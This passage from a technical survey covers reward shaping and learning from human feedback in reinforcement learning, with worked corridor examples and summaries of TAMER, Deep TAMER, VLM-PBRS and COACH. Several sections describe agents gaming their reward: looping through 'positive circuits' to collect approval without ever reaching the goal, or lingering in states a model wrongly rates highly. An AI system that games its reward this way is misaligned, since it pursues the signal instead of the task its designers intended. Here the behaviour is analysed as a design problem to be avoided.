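An agent that learns a table of Q-values can get the same benefit without a shaping reward. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a Q-learning agent that receives the shaping reward with one that instead starts with its estimate for every action in a state higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both agents go through the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount.

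For example, suppose both agents move left from C to B, with Φ = V* and a learning rate of 0.5. The shaped agent starts with estimates of 0, receives a reward of −0.171 and lowers its estimate for moving left from C to −0.0855. The unshaped agent starts with estimates of 0.9 for both moves at C and 0.81 for both at B. It receives no reward and changes its estimate for moving left from C to 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9) = 0.8145, which is also a drop of 0.0855. Both agents now prefer moving right from C by the same margin. The general proof repeats this argument for each step. The unshaped agent's initial values contribute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each temporal-difference error, and the shaped agent receives the same amount as reward.

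The two agents also behave alike if they choose actions by the differences between Q-values rather than their absolute size. This is true of the greedy rule, which picks the action with the highest value, of ε-greedy, which sometimes picks at random instead, and of softmax, which gives better actions higher probabilities. Wiewiora extends the result to SARSA and other temporal-difference methods, and advises designers with a table of discrete states to set the initial values instead of adding a shaping reward. A shaping reward remains useful with a neural network, whose initial values can't be set one state at a time because changing the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others.

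The equivalence also means that a poor potential can slow learning as badly as poor initial values. Wiewiora notes that an agent whose initial values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal for the first time. If the values start too high, that time is polynomial in a deterministic environment, because the agent lowers its estimate of each action it tries and moves on to untried ones.

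### Scale and offset

In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) worked out how the potential, the task reward and the initial Q-values interact. If all Q-values start at Q₀, the first update raises the estimate for an action only when its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. The designer wants the shaped reward to be above this threshold for good actions and below it for bad ones.

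In the corridor with Φ = V*, starting at Q₀ = −1 puts the threshold at −0.1. Walking into the wall at A gives −0.073, so its estimate rises, and an agent that tries this move first will keep repeating it until it explores. Starting at Q₀ = 1 puts the threshold at 0.1, so even the best move's estimate falls and the agent has to try everything. Müller and Kudenko found both problems on a 25-by-25 grid, again with the best values as potentials. Agents that started at −1 or 1 had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. Agents that started at 0 learned quickly but took much longer to become stable, because an untried action had the same estimate as the best one. A slightly pessimistic start, 0.01 away from zero, solved this.

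The scale of the potential also affects learning. If the designer multiplies all the potentials in the corridor by 10, entering G from D gives 1 − 10 = −9. This is still the best policy, since never entering G from D has a shaped return of −10. But if the agent's initial estimates are 0, its first success will act as a heavy punishment. When initial values are 0 and the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, Müller and Kudenko's conditions require every potential to lie between 0 and 1.

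Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state changes the reward at each step between non-terminal states by (γ − 1)c, so the designer can use it to cancel a step penalty. With γ = 0.95 and a penalty of −1, a constant of −20 adds 1 to the reward at each of these steps. Terminal states keep a potential of 0, however, so the agent gets a further bonus of about 20 for entering any terminal state, whether or not it has reached the goal.

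Müller and Kudenko tested such offsets on a grid with episodes of at most 250 steps. When the task gave a reward only at the goal, agents learned the best policy within 250,000 training steps only if the offset matched their initial values. With a penalty of −1 per step, agents with the matching offset learned very quickly in some runs. In others, they kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time, because timing out had given the same large bonus as reaching the goal. In Mountain Car, with the car's speed as the potential and a neural network instead of a table, the offset that cancelled the step penalty gave the best and most reliable results.

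Shaping can also penalise small steps toward the goal. When the potential is positive, a move earns a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential by more than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.008 at a potential of 0.8 and γ = 0.99. A robot arm that moves a little at a time may therefore make steady progress and still receive a small negative shaping reward at every step. Müller and Kudenko suggest a potential that grows exponentially as the agent nears the goal, so that the smallest step that earns a positive shaping reward no longer depends on where the agent is.

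### The end of an episode

The cancellation in the proof fails if the last state has a nonzero potential, because the agent never leaves that state and so its potential is never subtracted. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. One has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. From a state with a potential of 0 and with γ = 0.9, the agent receives 109 for the better ending and 900 for the worse one. Setting the potential of every terminal state to 0 restores the task rewards of 100 and 0.

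Grześ applies the same rule to episodes that stop at a time limit. The state where an episode stops must have a potential of 0 at that final step, but it can keep its usual potential whenever an episode passes through it.

This rule assumes that the agent also gives the last state a value of 0. As the previous section explained, an agent should often treat a time limit as an interruption and keep counting the value beyond it, in which case the designer must keep the potential too. Suppose time runs out as the agent steps from C to D, with Φ = V*. The shaped reward for the step and the shaped value of D are both 0, so the agent correctly estimates that the step loses nothing. If the designer sets D's potential to 0 but the agent keeps using its usual shaped value for D, the step wrongly appears to lose 0.9.

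### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as the trainer gives more feedback. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if each state keeps the potential it had when the agent arrived:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent arrived in s and t′ is the time it arrived in s′. Suppose C has a potential of 0.5 when the agent enters it, and the designer raises this to 0.9 before the agent moves on. The shaping reward for leaving C must subtract 0.5, because that was the potential used when the agent arrived. The potentials in the sum then cancel as before, leaving only the potential of the first state at the start.

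Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze where the shortest route took 41 steps. The agent received −1 per step and 100 at the goal. In one condition, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. The potentials kept changing in both conditions, but over 100 repetitions the agents still learned the 41-step route within 1,000 episodes, though they took longer than agents without shaping. Some researchers had previously assumed that an agent's policy could not converge before its shaping reward did.

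Wiewiora's equivalence does not hold when the potential changes during learning, because initial values cannot account for later changes. Bahrpeyma cautions that if the potential depends on the agent's own changing estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger problem whose state includes those estimates and does not automatically carry over to the original task.

Many agents use experience replay, which means they store their past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. If the potential has changed since the agent stored a step, the designer also has to decide which version to use. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of recalculating the reward, with very different consequences.

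Suppose the potentials have reached the best values, and the agent's shaped value estimates for B and D are correctly 0. The memory contains a step left from C, stored when C had a potential of 0.5, and a step right, stored after it had risen to 0.9. If the program updates only the potential of the state the agent entered, the two rewards are:

- **Left:** 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.229
- **Right:** 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0

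The agent now prefers the wrong direction. If the program instead recalculates both potentials with their current numbers, moving left gives −0.171 and moving right gives 0, which are the correct values.

Recalculating the shaping rewards for the stored steps consistently produces an ordinary problem with a fixed potential, so the original theorem applies. After the potential is next revised, the agent faces another such problem with the same best policies but different shaped values. The theorems do not establish how well a neural network will adapt to these changes.

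### Choosing a potential

Since the ideal potential is the best value function, designers look for a cheap estimate of it. Distance to the goal is a common choice. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, which Klassen summarises, the agent crosses a grid from one corner to the opposite one and receives −1 per step, without discounting. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Away from the edges, the agent can therefore expect to make about 0.8 units of progress per move, which suggests this potential:

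Φ(s) = −(distance to the goal) / 0.8

A move towards the goal then has an expected shaped reward of about −1 + 0.8 / 0.8 = 0, while a move away has about −2. These values are close to the true advantages, though the designer knew only the layout and the success rate. Ng and colleagues also tried half this potential, which might represent a designer who underestimates the distance. If walls blocked the direct route, the shaping reward would sometimes favour moves in the wrong direction, and the agent would have to learn to ignore it.

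Subgoals can define the potential when a task has recognisable stages. In another experiment, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. If the whole task takes roughly t steps and the stages are about equally long, an agent that has collected n flags has about t(5 − n − 0.5)/5 steps left, where the 0.5 assumes it is halfway through the current stage. The potential is the negative of this estimate. With t = 100, it is −50 after two flags and −30 after three, so collecting the third flag gives a shaping reward of 20. The state has to record how many flags the agent has collected, because the potential depends on that number.

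A designer can also use value estimates from an earlier agent, even a poor one. The first section gave the values for an agent that moves at random in the corridor: 0.275, 0.336, 0.472 and 0.712. With these as potentials, moving right from C gives 0.9 × 0.712 − 0.472 = 0.169 and moving left gives −0.170. Moving right also gives the higher reward in the other three cells, so an agent that considered only its next reward would walk straight to G. Other methods use the agent's own current estimates, so the potential changes throughout training.

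### Learning a potential from judgements of images

All these potentials need some knowledge of distances, stages or values. A judge who can only tell which of two situations looks closer to success can still supply one. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, built a system called VLM-PBRS in which a vision-language model, an AI model that processes both images and text, takes the place of a human judge. The designer writes a short description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer", and the system proceeds as follows:

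1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without guidance, and the system saves images of what happens.
2. Every 4,000 steps, the system picks 20 random pairs of saved images and asks the vision-language model which image in each pair is closer to the goal. The model can also answer that there is no difference.
3. A smaller neural network learns from the answers to give each image a score, r.
4. The system converts the scores into potentials and recalculates the shaping rewards of all the stored steps.
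5. The agent continues training on the task reward plus the new shaping reward.

The network learns its scores from the Bradley-Terry model, which relates scores to choices:

probability of preferring image 1 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If two images have scores of 2 and 0, the network predicts that the judge will prefer the first 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded answers more probable. The potential is Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−r)), where r is the image's score, or 0 if the state is terminal. This keeps every potential between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, for the reasons given in the 2025 paper. The two images have potentials of 0.793 and 0.45, so at γ = 0.99 a move from the worse situation to the better one earns a shaping reward of 0.335.

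Müller and Kudenko tested the system on seven simulated robot tasks. Four came from Meta-World, where an arm handles an object on a table, and three from Franka Kitchen, where the target is one of many objects in view. The task reward was 1 for every step the object was in its goal position and 0 otherwise. They used small models, with 16 billion parameters for Meta-World and 8 billion for Franka Kitchen, and trained five agents with each method on each task.

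To measure the quality of the judgements, they compared the models' answers for 10,000 ordered pairs of images per task with answers calculated from the true positions of the arm and the object. Always choosing the same side would have been right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct judgements | Learning compared with the task reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Open the microwave | 75.3% | Faster |
| Turn on the top burner | 70.2% | Faster |
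| Flip the light switch | 60.4% | Faster |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster, and better than a hand-written reward |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better |

The accuracy of the judgements alone does not predict how fast an agent learns. Agents in the button and window tasks learned good policies within 200,000 steps. Agents in the kitchen tasks had more accurate judgements but learned more slowly and less reliably, because those tasks are harder to explore. The Meta-World model also favoured whichever image came second, choosing it at least 80% of the time. Randomly ordering the images spreads these mistakes evenly over good and bad ones, so the mistakes weaken the scores without consistently favouring the wrong situations.

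A comparison with RL-VLM-F shows what the potential contributes. RL-VLM-F also learns scores from a vision-language model's preferences, but uses them directly as reward. Müller and Kudenko added this reward to the task reward so that both methods had the same goal. RL-VLM-F helped about as much as VLM-PBRS on the window and microwave tasks, but interfered with learning to press the button, turn on the burner and flip the switch. An agent that receives a score at every step can gain reward by staying in a situation that the model wrongly rates highly, whereas with a potential it gains nothing by staying there.

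To find out how much accuracy matters, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave wrong judgements at a chosen rate. In 20 runs of the door task at each rate, judgements that were right 60% of the time were enough to speed up learning. Judgements that were wrong more often than right tended to slow learning at first. But even when every judgement was wrong, the agents learned the task and eventually did better than agents without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the misleading rewards still made the agents explore more.

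They did not test human judges. A run of a million steps uses about 5,000 judgements, which would take a person about seven hours at five seconds each. Fewer judgements might be enough. In the Meta-World tasks, 10 pairs per round worked about as well as 20 or 40, though 5 were clearly worse.

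## Deciding how far ahead the agent should count approval

A designer who uses a trainer's approval as the agent's reward has to choose a discount factor, γ. With γ = 0, the agent picks the move it expects to get the most immediate approval. With γ close to 1, it looks for the policy that collects the most approval over time, and that policy may never finish the task.

### Approval as ordinary reward

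In *Cobot* (2001), Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people met to chat. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, bringing up sports, starting a word game or staying silent. Users could type commands to reward or punish it, and hugs and spanks counted as weaker reward and punishment. The program credited this feedback to Cobot's latest action and passed some of the credit back to earlier ones, as reinforcement learning normally does with reward. Isbell told Knox and Stone that the discount factor was 0.7 (*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, 2014), so feedback three actions ahead counted for about a third of its full weight.

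Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every 20 actions. The program learned separate values for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was present, so that a few enthusiastic trainers could not decide everything. Cobot learned to act on users' preferences when those were clear. But its average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues explain that users got bored with its behaviour and that satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback.

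Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied how people use such a reward signal. In a computer game, 18 people used rewards and punishments to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot used Q-learning with γ = 0.75 and learned from the sum of the human and task rewards. In the first quarter of the session, when the robot usually performed worst, 16 of the 18 people gave more rewards than punishments. Across all sessions, 69.8% of the human feedback was positive.

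People also gave rewards to guide the robot's next action. In the corridor, a trainer might similarly press the approval button to encourage a step right just after the agent has stepped left, and Q-learning would then reinforce the step left. Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate way to give guidance, and in a second study the robot learned significantly better on several measures. In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal also found that people changed how they trained the robot as they formed an idea of how it learned. The same action could therefore earn different feedback later in a session, but Q-learning assumes a fixed reward function.

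### Counting the future twice

Approval can mislead an agent even if the trainer is consistent and makes no mistakes. Suppose a trainer in the corridor gives 1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left, and the agent learns from this feedback alone. With γ = 0.9, walking from B to G earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Stepping back and forth between B and C forever earns (1 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.81) = 2.89. The policy with the highest return is to walk to D and then move back and forth between D and C forever, which earns 3.61 from B. With γ = 0, the agent compares only 1 with −0.5, so it steps right in every cell and reaches G.

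The far-sighted agent avoids G because reaching it ends the episode, and the agent then receives no more approval. How large γ can be before the agent starts avoiding G depends on how strongly the trainer disapproves of steps left.

| Feedback for a step right | Feedback for a step left | The agent stops going to G when γ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.82 |
| 1 | −0.9 | 0.97 |
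| 1 | −1 | No limit below 1 |

Cobot and the kitchen robot had discount factors of 0.7 and 0.75. These would be low enough for the trainer who gives −0.5, but too high for one who gives only approval.

A person who approves of an action has already considered its long-term effect, so the approval resembles the action's value more than a one-step reward. Adding up this feedback over time counts the same future success repeatedly.

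More precise feedback would not solve this. As the second section showed, an agent that receives the correct values as reward earns more by stepping between C and D forever than by entering G. With γ = 0, it would choose correctly everywhere. The agent could safely add up feedback that matched each move's advantage, but trainers tend to give good moves positive feedback instead of 0.

Ignoring future approval can also be a mistake. A trainer who stays silent until the agent enters G, and then gives 1, is supplying the task reward. An agent with γ = 0 would learn only to step right from D, while an agent with γ = 0.9 could learn the whole route. The right discount factor depends on whether the trainer is judging each move or rewarding the final result.

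### TAMER

In *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) assumed that trainers judge actions. A TAMER agent learns a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the trainer's feedback for action a in state s, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. It never adds up future feedback, so its discount factor γ is effectively 0.

Learning Ĥ is a supervised learning problem, which means fitting a function to examples with known answers. Each action that the trainer judges is an example, and the feedback is the answer. In the simplest version, the program describes each state and action by a list of numbers called features, f, and predicts feedback by multiplying each feature by a weight, w, and adding up the results. At every step, Knox and Stone's algorithm does the following:

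1. Read the feedback, h, that the trainer has given since the last step.
2. If h is not 0, calculate the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), for the previous action and update the weights: w ← w + α × error × f.
3. Observe the new state and predict the feedback for each possible action.
4. Take the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose the model for the corridor has a separate weight for each move in each cell, all the weights start at 0, and α is 0.5. At C, both moves have a prediction of 0, and the agent happens to go left. The trainer gives −0.5, so the prediction for moving left from C drops to −0.25. The next time the agent is at C, it moves right because that move has the higher prediction. The trainer gives 1, and the prediction for that move rises to 0.5.

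The agent has explored both moves even though it always took the one with the highest prediction. Disapproval lowers the prediction for a bad action until another looks better, so the trainer controls the exploration. This works only if the trainer recognises when a better action exists. If they approve of a mediocre action, the agent may never try anything else. Knox and Stone therefore advise designers to add another form of exploration when the trainer may not know about every good action.

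TAMER skips the update when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may be distracted or may have stopped training because the agent is already satisfactory. If the program treated silence as feedback of 0, the prediction of 0.5 for moving right from C would fall to 0.25 after one silent step and 0.125 after another, even though the trainer's opinion had not changed. In some of Knox and Stone's later experiments on a grid, however, the program updated the model after every step, whether or not the trainer had responded.

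The model also has to adapt to the trainer, who may expect more as the agent improves. Knox and Stone recommend learning methods that can update after each new example and give recent feedback more weight. The model's predictions don't have to match the size of the trainer's feedback, as long as they rank the actions in the same order.

A working Sarsa agent normally learns long-term values, but a designer can turn it into TAMER with a few changes. Under Knox and Stone's instructions, the designer sets the discount factor γ to 0, replaces the task reward with the human feedback h, always takes the action with the highest prediction, and skips updates when the human gives no feedback. The designer also removes the mechanism that spreads credit over earlier steps and considers lowering the learning rate to 0.01 or less.

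### Tetris and Mountain Car

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two tasks with very different speeds. In Tetris, an action was the final placement of a falling piece, so people had time to judge each one. The program predicted feedback from how a placement would change 22 features, including column heights and the number of holes.

Nine people, four of whom had no background in computer science, trained Tetris agents. They could press a key several times to make their feedback stronger. Knox and Stone let them practise for two runs and reported the results of the third. These agents learned far faster than agents trained on the task reward, but the best task-reward agents later played much better.

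Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent further. TAMER does not learn from the score, so the agent could not improve without their feedback. Knox and Stone suspect that the learning method also limited the agents. It made small updates with a constant learning rate, and similar methods had done poorly in Tetris without a trainer. Their own Sarsa agent cleared only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. The 22 features may also have been good enough to express an excellent policy but not to predict feedback accurately.

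In Mountain Car, the agent chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each one separately. The program therefore divided each piece of feedback among several recent actions (a later section explains how). Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, with the first agent as practice. Knox and Stone compared the results with two Sarsa agents that learned from the task reward. They had tuned one to collect the most reward over 3 episodes and the other over 20.

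On average, the TAMER agents did better than the first Sarsa agent throughout. They beat the second for the first five episodes and then did about as well. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the Sarsa agent tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

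These experiments show that people can train agents quickly with γ = 0, but not that γ = 0 is better than a higher value, because the Sarsa agents differed in both their source of reward and their discount factor.

### Positive feedback and the discount factor

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, examined the discount factor, γ. They noticed that all earlier systems trained by human reward discounted the future more heavily than is usual in reinforcement learning, where γ is rarely below 0.9. The one apparent exception used γ = 0.99 but took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead had only 13% of its full weight.

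They suspected that this habit had protected the agents from the trainers' tendency to approve. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more approval than disapproval in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers had agents that could not clear ten lines per game, yet their feedback was positive overall.

Knox and Stone use the term "positive circuit" for a loop that earns more approval than disapproval each time around. The loop between C and D in the corridor is an example. With γ = 1, repeating a positive circuit forever has an infinite return, which exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 per step still has a return of about 50.

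Their first experiment used feedback models from the 19 people who had trained Mountain Car agents. They froze each model and had new agents learn from its predictions with discount factors between 0 and 1. Each agent practised for 4,000 episodes, and an episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top of the hill. Agents ended up with the worst possible score for all 19 models with γ = 1, and for 18 of them with γ = 0.99. The agents with γ = 1 were trained to maximise total predicted approval, and for every model they collected more of it per episode than those with γ = 0, even though they failed at the task.

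But the original trainers had taught agents with γ = 0, and they might have given different feedback if they had watched a far-sighted agent. So in a second experiment, Knox and Stone had people train agents that each used one of five discount factors during training. They recruited the trainers online and asked them to "teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible" on a 30-cell grid, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Training stopped when the agent had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

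The agents used VI-TAMER, which learned a feedback model as TAMER does but treated the model's predictions as reward and planned ahead with value iteration, a method that repeatedly recalculates the value of each cell from the values of its neighbours. The algorithm had a model of how the grid worked and updated every cell about 40 times during each 0.8-second step. The agent's policy was therefore usually close to the best one for the feedback it had received, and slow learning was unlikely to explain a failure.

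Success declined steadily as γ rose. The number of agents that reached the water all five times was significantly lower with γ = 0.9 than with γ = 0 (p = 0.03), and the difference was clearer with γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference was not significant with γ = 0.7. Each group had only 7 to 10 people, 42 in all, so the experiment was too small to show whether γ = 0.7 works as well as γ = 0.

Trainers partly adapted to the agents. With γ = 0, all gave more approval than disapproval, but with γ = 0.99 or 1, most gave more disapproval. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the robot barely responded to reward and that only punishment worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 final feedback models contained at least one positive circuit, including half of those from trainers who mostly disapproved. Within each group, the agents that never reached the water received a more positive mix of feedback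 than those that did.

Making all feedback negative would remove positive circuits, because every extra step would lower the agent's total reward. Knox and Stone reject this because the agent would learn to end the episode as soon as possible, whether or not the ending was good. In the second section, a large enough step penalty had the same effect, making falling into the pit the best policy.

### Letting the task continue after the goal

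If the agent avoids the goal because approval stops there, the designer can let approval continue. Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, tried this by sending the agent straight back to the start when it reached the goal and treating the whole session as one continuing task. In the corridor, entering G would then take the agent to A, and later rewards would still count toward its return. With feedback of 1 for each step right, walking to G repeatedly would earn 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, compared with at most 2.89 for any loop between two cells. In a continuing task with γ below 1, adding the same number to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, so a trainer's general tendency to approve no longer matters.

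In Knox and Stone's full report of the experiment, 107 people trained agents on the same grid with the same five discount factors. Success was similar for every γ below 1, and the highest proportion of agents reached the water five times at γ = 0.99. The earlier sign that approval hurt the far-sighted agents disappeared.

Far-sighted agents had also learned more about the task. Knox and Stone took the agents that had reached the water five times and tested them from ten cells that were not on the shortest route. Of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route near the end, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one of the 14 agents with γ = 0.9 and one of the 12 with γ = 1 did so, and none with γ below 0.9 did. A far-sighted agent can treat the water as a source of later approval and plan a new route to it. An agent with γ = 0 learns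 only which move the trainer liked in each cell. Some of the difference in the first test may be due to how often the agents visited the ten cells during training, which may have varied with the discount factor.

This success depended on a planner that could update the whole grid at every step. In larger tasks, agents mostly update the values of states near their current one. Knox and Stone tested a planner that works this way, also with γ = 0.99 and the continuing task. The median agent took 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for agents that updated every cell. Knox and Stone think positive feedback was again the cause. All values start at 0, so approval makes the places the agent has already visited look better than those it hasn't. The agent stays near them, which gives the trainer no chance to approve of moves closer to the water.

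Results were similar in Mountain Car. Using the 19 frozen feedback models, Knox and Stone returned the agent to the start after each success. With γ = 0.99, this reduced the average episode by 153 steps, but agents still did much worse than with γ = 0.7. Agents with γ = 0.7 needed about 8 fewer steps than those with γ = 0, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In a final experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit to the grid, closer to the start than the water was. The planner that updated every cell again did best when the task continued after each ending. When the episodes ended normally, it did worse than the planner that updated only nearby cells, probably because the latter was less likely to find the positive circuits that would have earned it more approval.

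Knox and Stone recommend γ = 0 for practical systems and suggest that researchers work on far-sighted agents in continuing tasks. Their evidence for far-sighted learning comes from a small grid that the program already had a model of. The drawback of γ = 0 is that the trainer has to do all the planning. Knox, Stone and Breazeal write in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (2013) that the trainer "must micromanage the agent's behavior". If someone blocks the usual route, the trainer has to teach the agent a new one.

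### Deep TAMER

The original TAMER experiments used features chosen by the designers, such as column heights in Tetris. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a deep neural network to predict a trainer's feedback directly from images of the screen. Such networks normally need far more examples than a person can provide. Warnell and colleagues therefore first trained part of the network to compress and reconstruct screen images, which requires no feedback, and then trained only the remaining layers on the trainer's judgements. The program also stored the feedback and reused it for many updates. The agent still took the action with the highest predicted feedback, so γ remained 0.

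"Deep TAMER" tested its method on the Atari game Bowling, which the leading reinforcement learning methods of the time played badly. The score comes only after the ball has rolled down the lane, while a trainer can judge the aim at once. After 15 minutes of feedback, the agent played better than people did.

Bowling is no longer hard for agents without a human trainer. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 learned from the game score alone and beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari benchmark, though it needed far more play than a person could watch. Newer approaches to human feedback have also replaced Deep TAMER's. GUIDE, which a later section describes, trains on both real-time feedback and task reward, and language model developers mostly ask people to compare two answers instead of approving of one.

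## Reading feedback as a comparison or as a vote for an action

TAMER learns a fixed rating for each action, so a step right from C should earn the same feedback on the hundredth visit as on the first. But many trainers give less feedback over time. Cobot's satisfied users tended to stop rewarding it, and most of the Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that people judge an action against what the agent already does, so they praise it when it is new and stop once it is routine.

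Trainers also stop giving feedback when they are tired, so fading feedback is weak evidence that they are comparing each action with the agent's earlier behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore tested whether trainers would praise or punish the same action in the same place depending on how the agent had behaved before.

### The virtual dog experiment

Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell on a grid as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. The experimenters told them that their dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from an electric shock to praise and treats.

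The dog followed a script and did not learn. In the first two episodes it behaved in one of the three ways, and in the third it always took the alright route, so the first step of the third episode was the same for everyone.

| First two episodes | Third episode | Mean feedback for its first step | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 |

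Participants whose dog had improved gave significantly more positive feedback than either other group (p < 0.01). Fatigue cannot explain this, because everyone had trained for the same number of episodes. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

### How the advantage changes with the policy

The advantage of an action, Q minus V, also depends on what the agent usually does. Suppose the agent at C moves right with probability p and plays perfectly afterwards. Moving right has a value of 0.9 and moving left 0.729, so V(C) = 0.9p + 0.729(1 − p). The advantage is then 0.171(1 − p) for moving right and −0.171p for moving left.

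| Chance of moving right from C | Advantage of right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.086 | −0.086 |
| 0.9 | 0.017 | −0.154 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.171 |

A trainer who gave these numbers as feedback would praise the agent for starting to move right, then gradually stop praising it. The trainer would also disapprove more of mistakes as they became rarer.

A mediocre action can even have a positive advantage for one agent and a negative advantage for another. If the agent could also stay at C for one step, staying would have a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This would be an improvement for an agent that always moves left, with an advantage of 0.081, but a mistake for one that always moves right, with an advantage of −0.09. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers deliberately praise a poor attempt that improves on the last one and punish the same attempt later.

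The results of the dog experiment only partly match the advantage. If a dog always takes the alright route, taking it again has an advantage of 0, yet participants punished the dog for doing so. They may have compared the dog with its past behaviour when it improved and with the best route when it did not. The results show that feedback depends on the agent's policy, but not that it equals the advantage.

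### Deriving COACH

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, uses feedback as an estimate of the advantage. It builds on policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. The policy π depends on a list of parameters, θ, and the program changes them in the direction that raises the expected return most steeply:

gradient of expected return = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits s, with later visits discounted, and ∇π(s, a) lists how fast the probability of action a changes with each parameter. The COACH update follows in three steps:

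1. The probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. Subtracting V(s) from every Q(s, a) therefore leaves the gradient unchanged, and the advantage, A, can replace Q.
2. The agent cannot try every action in every state before each update, so the program uses the action the agent has just taken. Frequent actions would count too much, so it divides by π(s, a). This gives θ ← θ + αA(s, a)∇π(s, a)/π(s, a).
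3. An ordinary actor-critic agent estimates A with the temporal-difference error. COACH uses the trainer's feedback, f, instead:

θ ← θ + αf∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

Suppose the agent at C has a preference of 0 for each move and converts preferences into probabilities with softmax. It moves right and the trainer gives 1. With α = 0.5, the preference for right rises to 0.25 and the preference for left falls to −0.25, so the probability of moving right rises from 0.5 to 0.62. A second approval raises it to 0.71. If the trainer then stops giving feedback, f is 0 and the policy does not change.

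MacGlashan and colleagues show that this update converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. They assume that the feedback for action a in state s averages Q(s, a) − v(s), where Q(s, a) is the action's value under the agent's current policy and v(s) is any number that doesn't depend on the action.

The freedom to choose v(s) matters because true advantages average 0 over the agent's own choices, while nearly all of Knox and Stone's trainers gave more approval than disapproval. This excess approval doesn't change COACH's average update if a trainer is equally generous to every action in a state. Judging actions by the agent's current policy is harder, because trainers would need to know how likely the agent is to take each action now and later, which they can only estimate from what they have seen it do.

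### Matching the learner to the feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues tested what happens when feedback does not fit the algorithm by comparing COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER on an 8-by-5 grid. The start and the goal were at opposite ends of one edge, and the agent had to go around six penalty cells between them. A program gave one of three kinds of feedback, and each learner trained 99 times on each kind.

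| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: 5 at the goal, −1 in a penalty cell | Best | Sometimes failed | Poor |
| Action ratings: the same, plus 1 for each correct action | Failed by avoiding the goal | Best | Almost as good as TAMER |
| Advantage under the current policy | Still failing after 100 episodes in 14% of runs | Never improved in 29% of runs | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback that suited its assumptions. COACH did poorly with the task reward because only the last action before the goal received credit. When MacGlashan and colleagues let feedback also affect earlier actions, COACH learned reasonably well, though more slowly than Q-learning.

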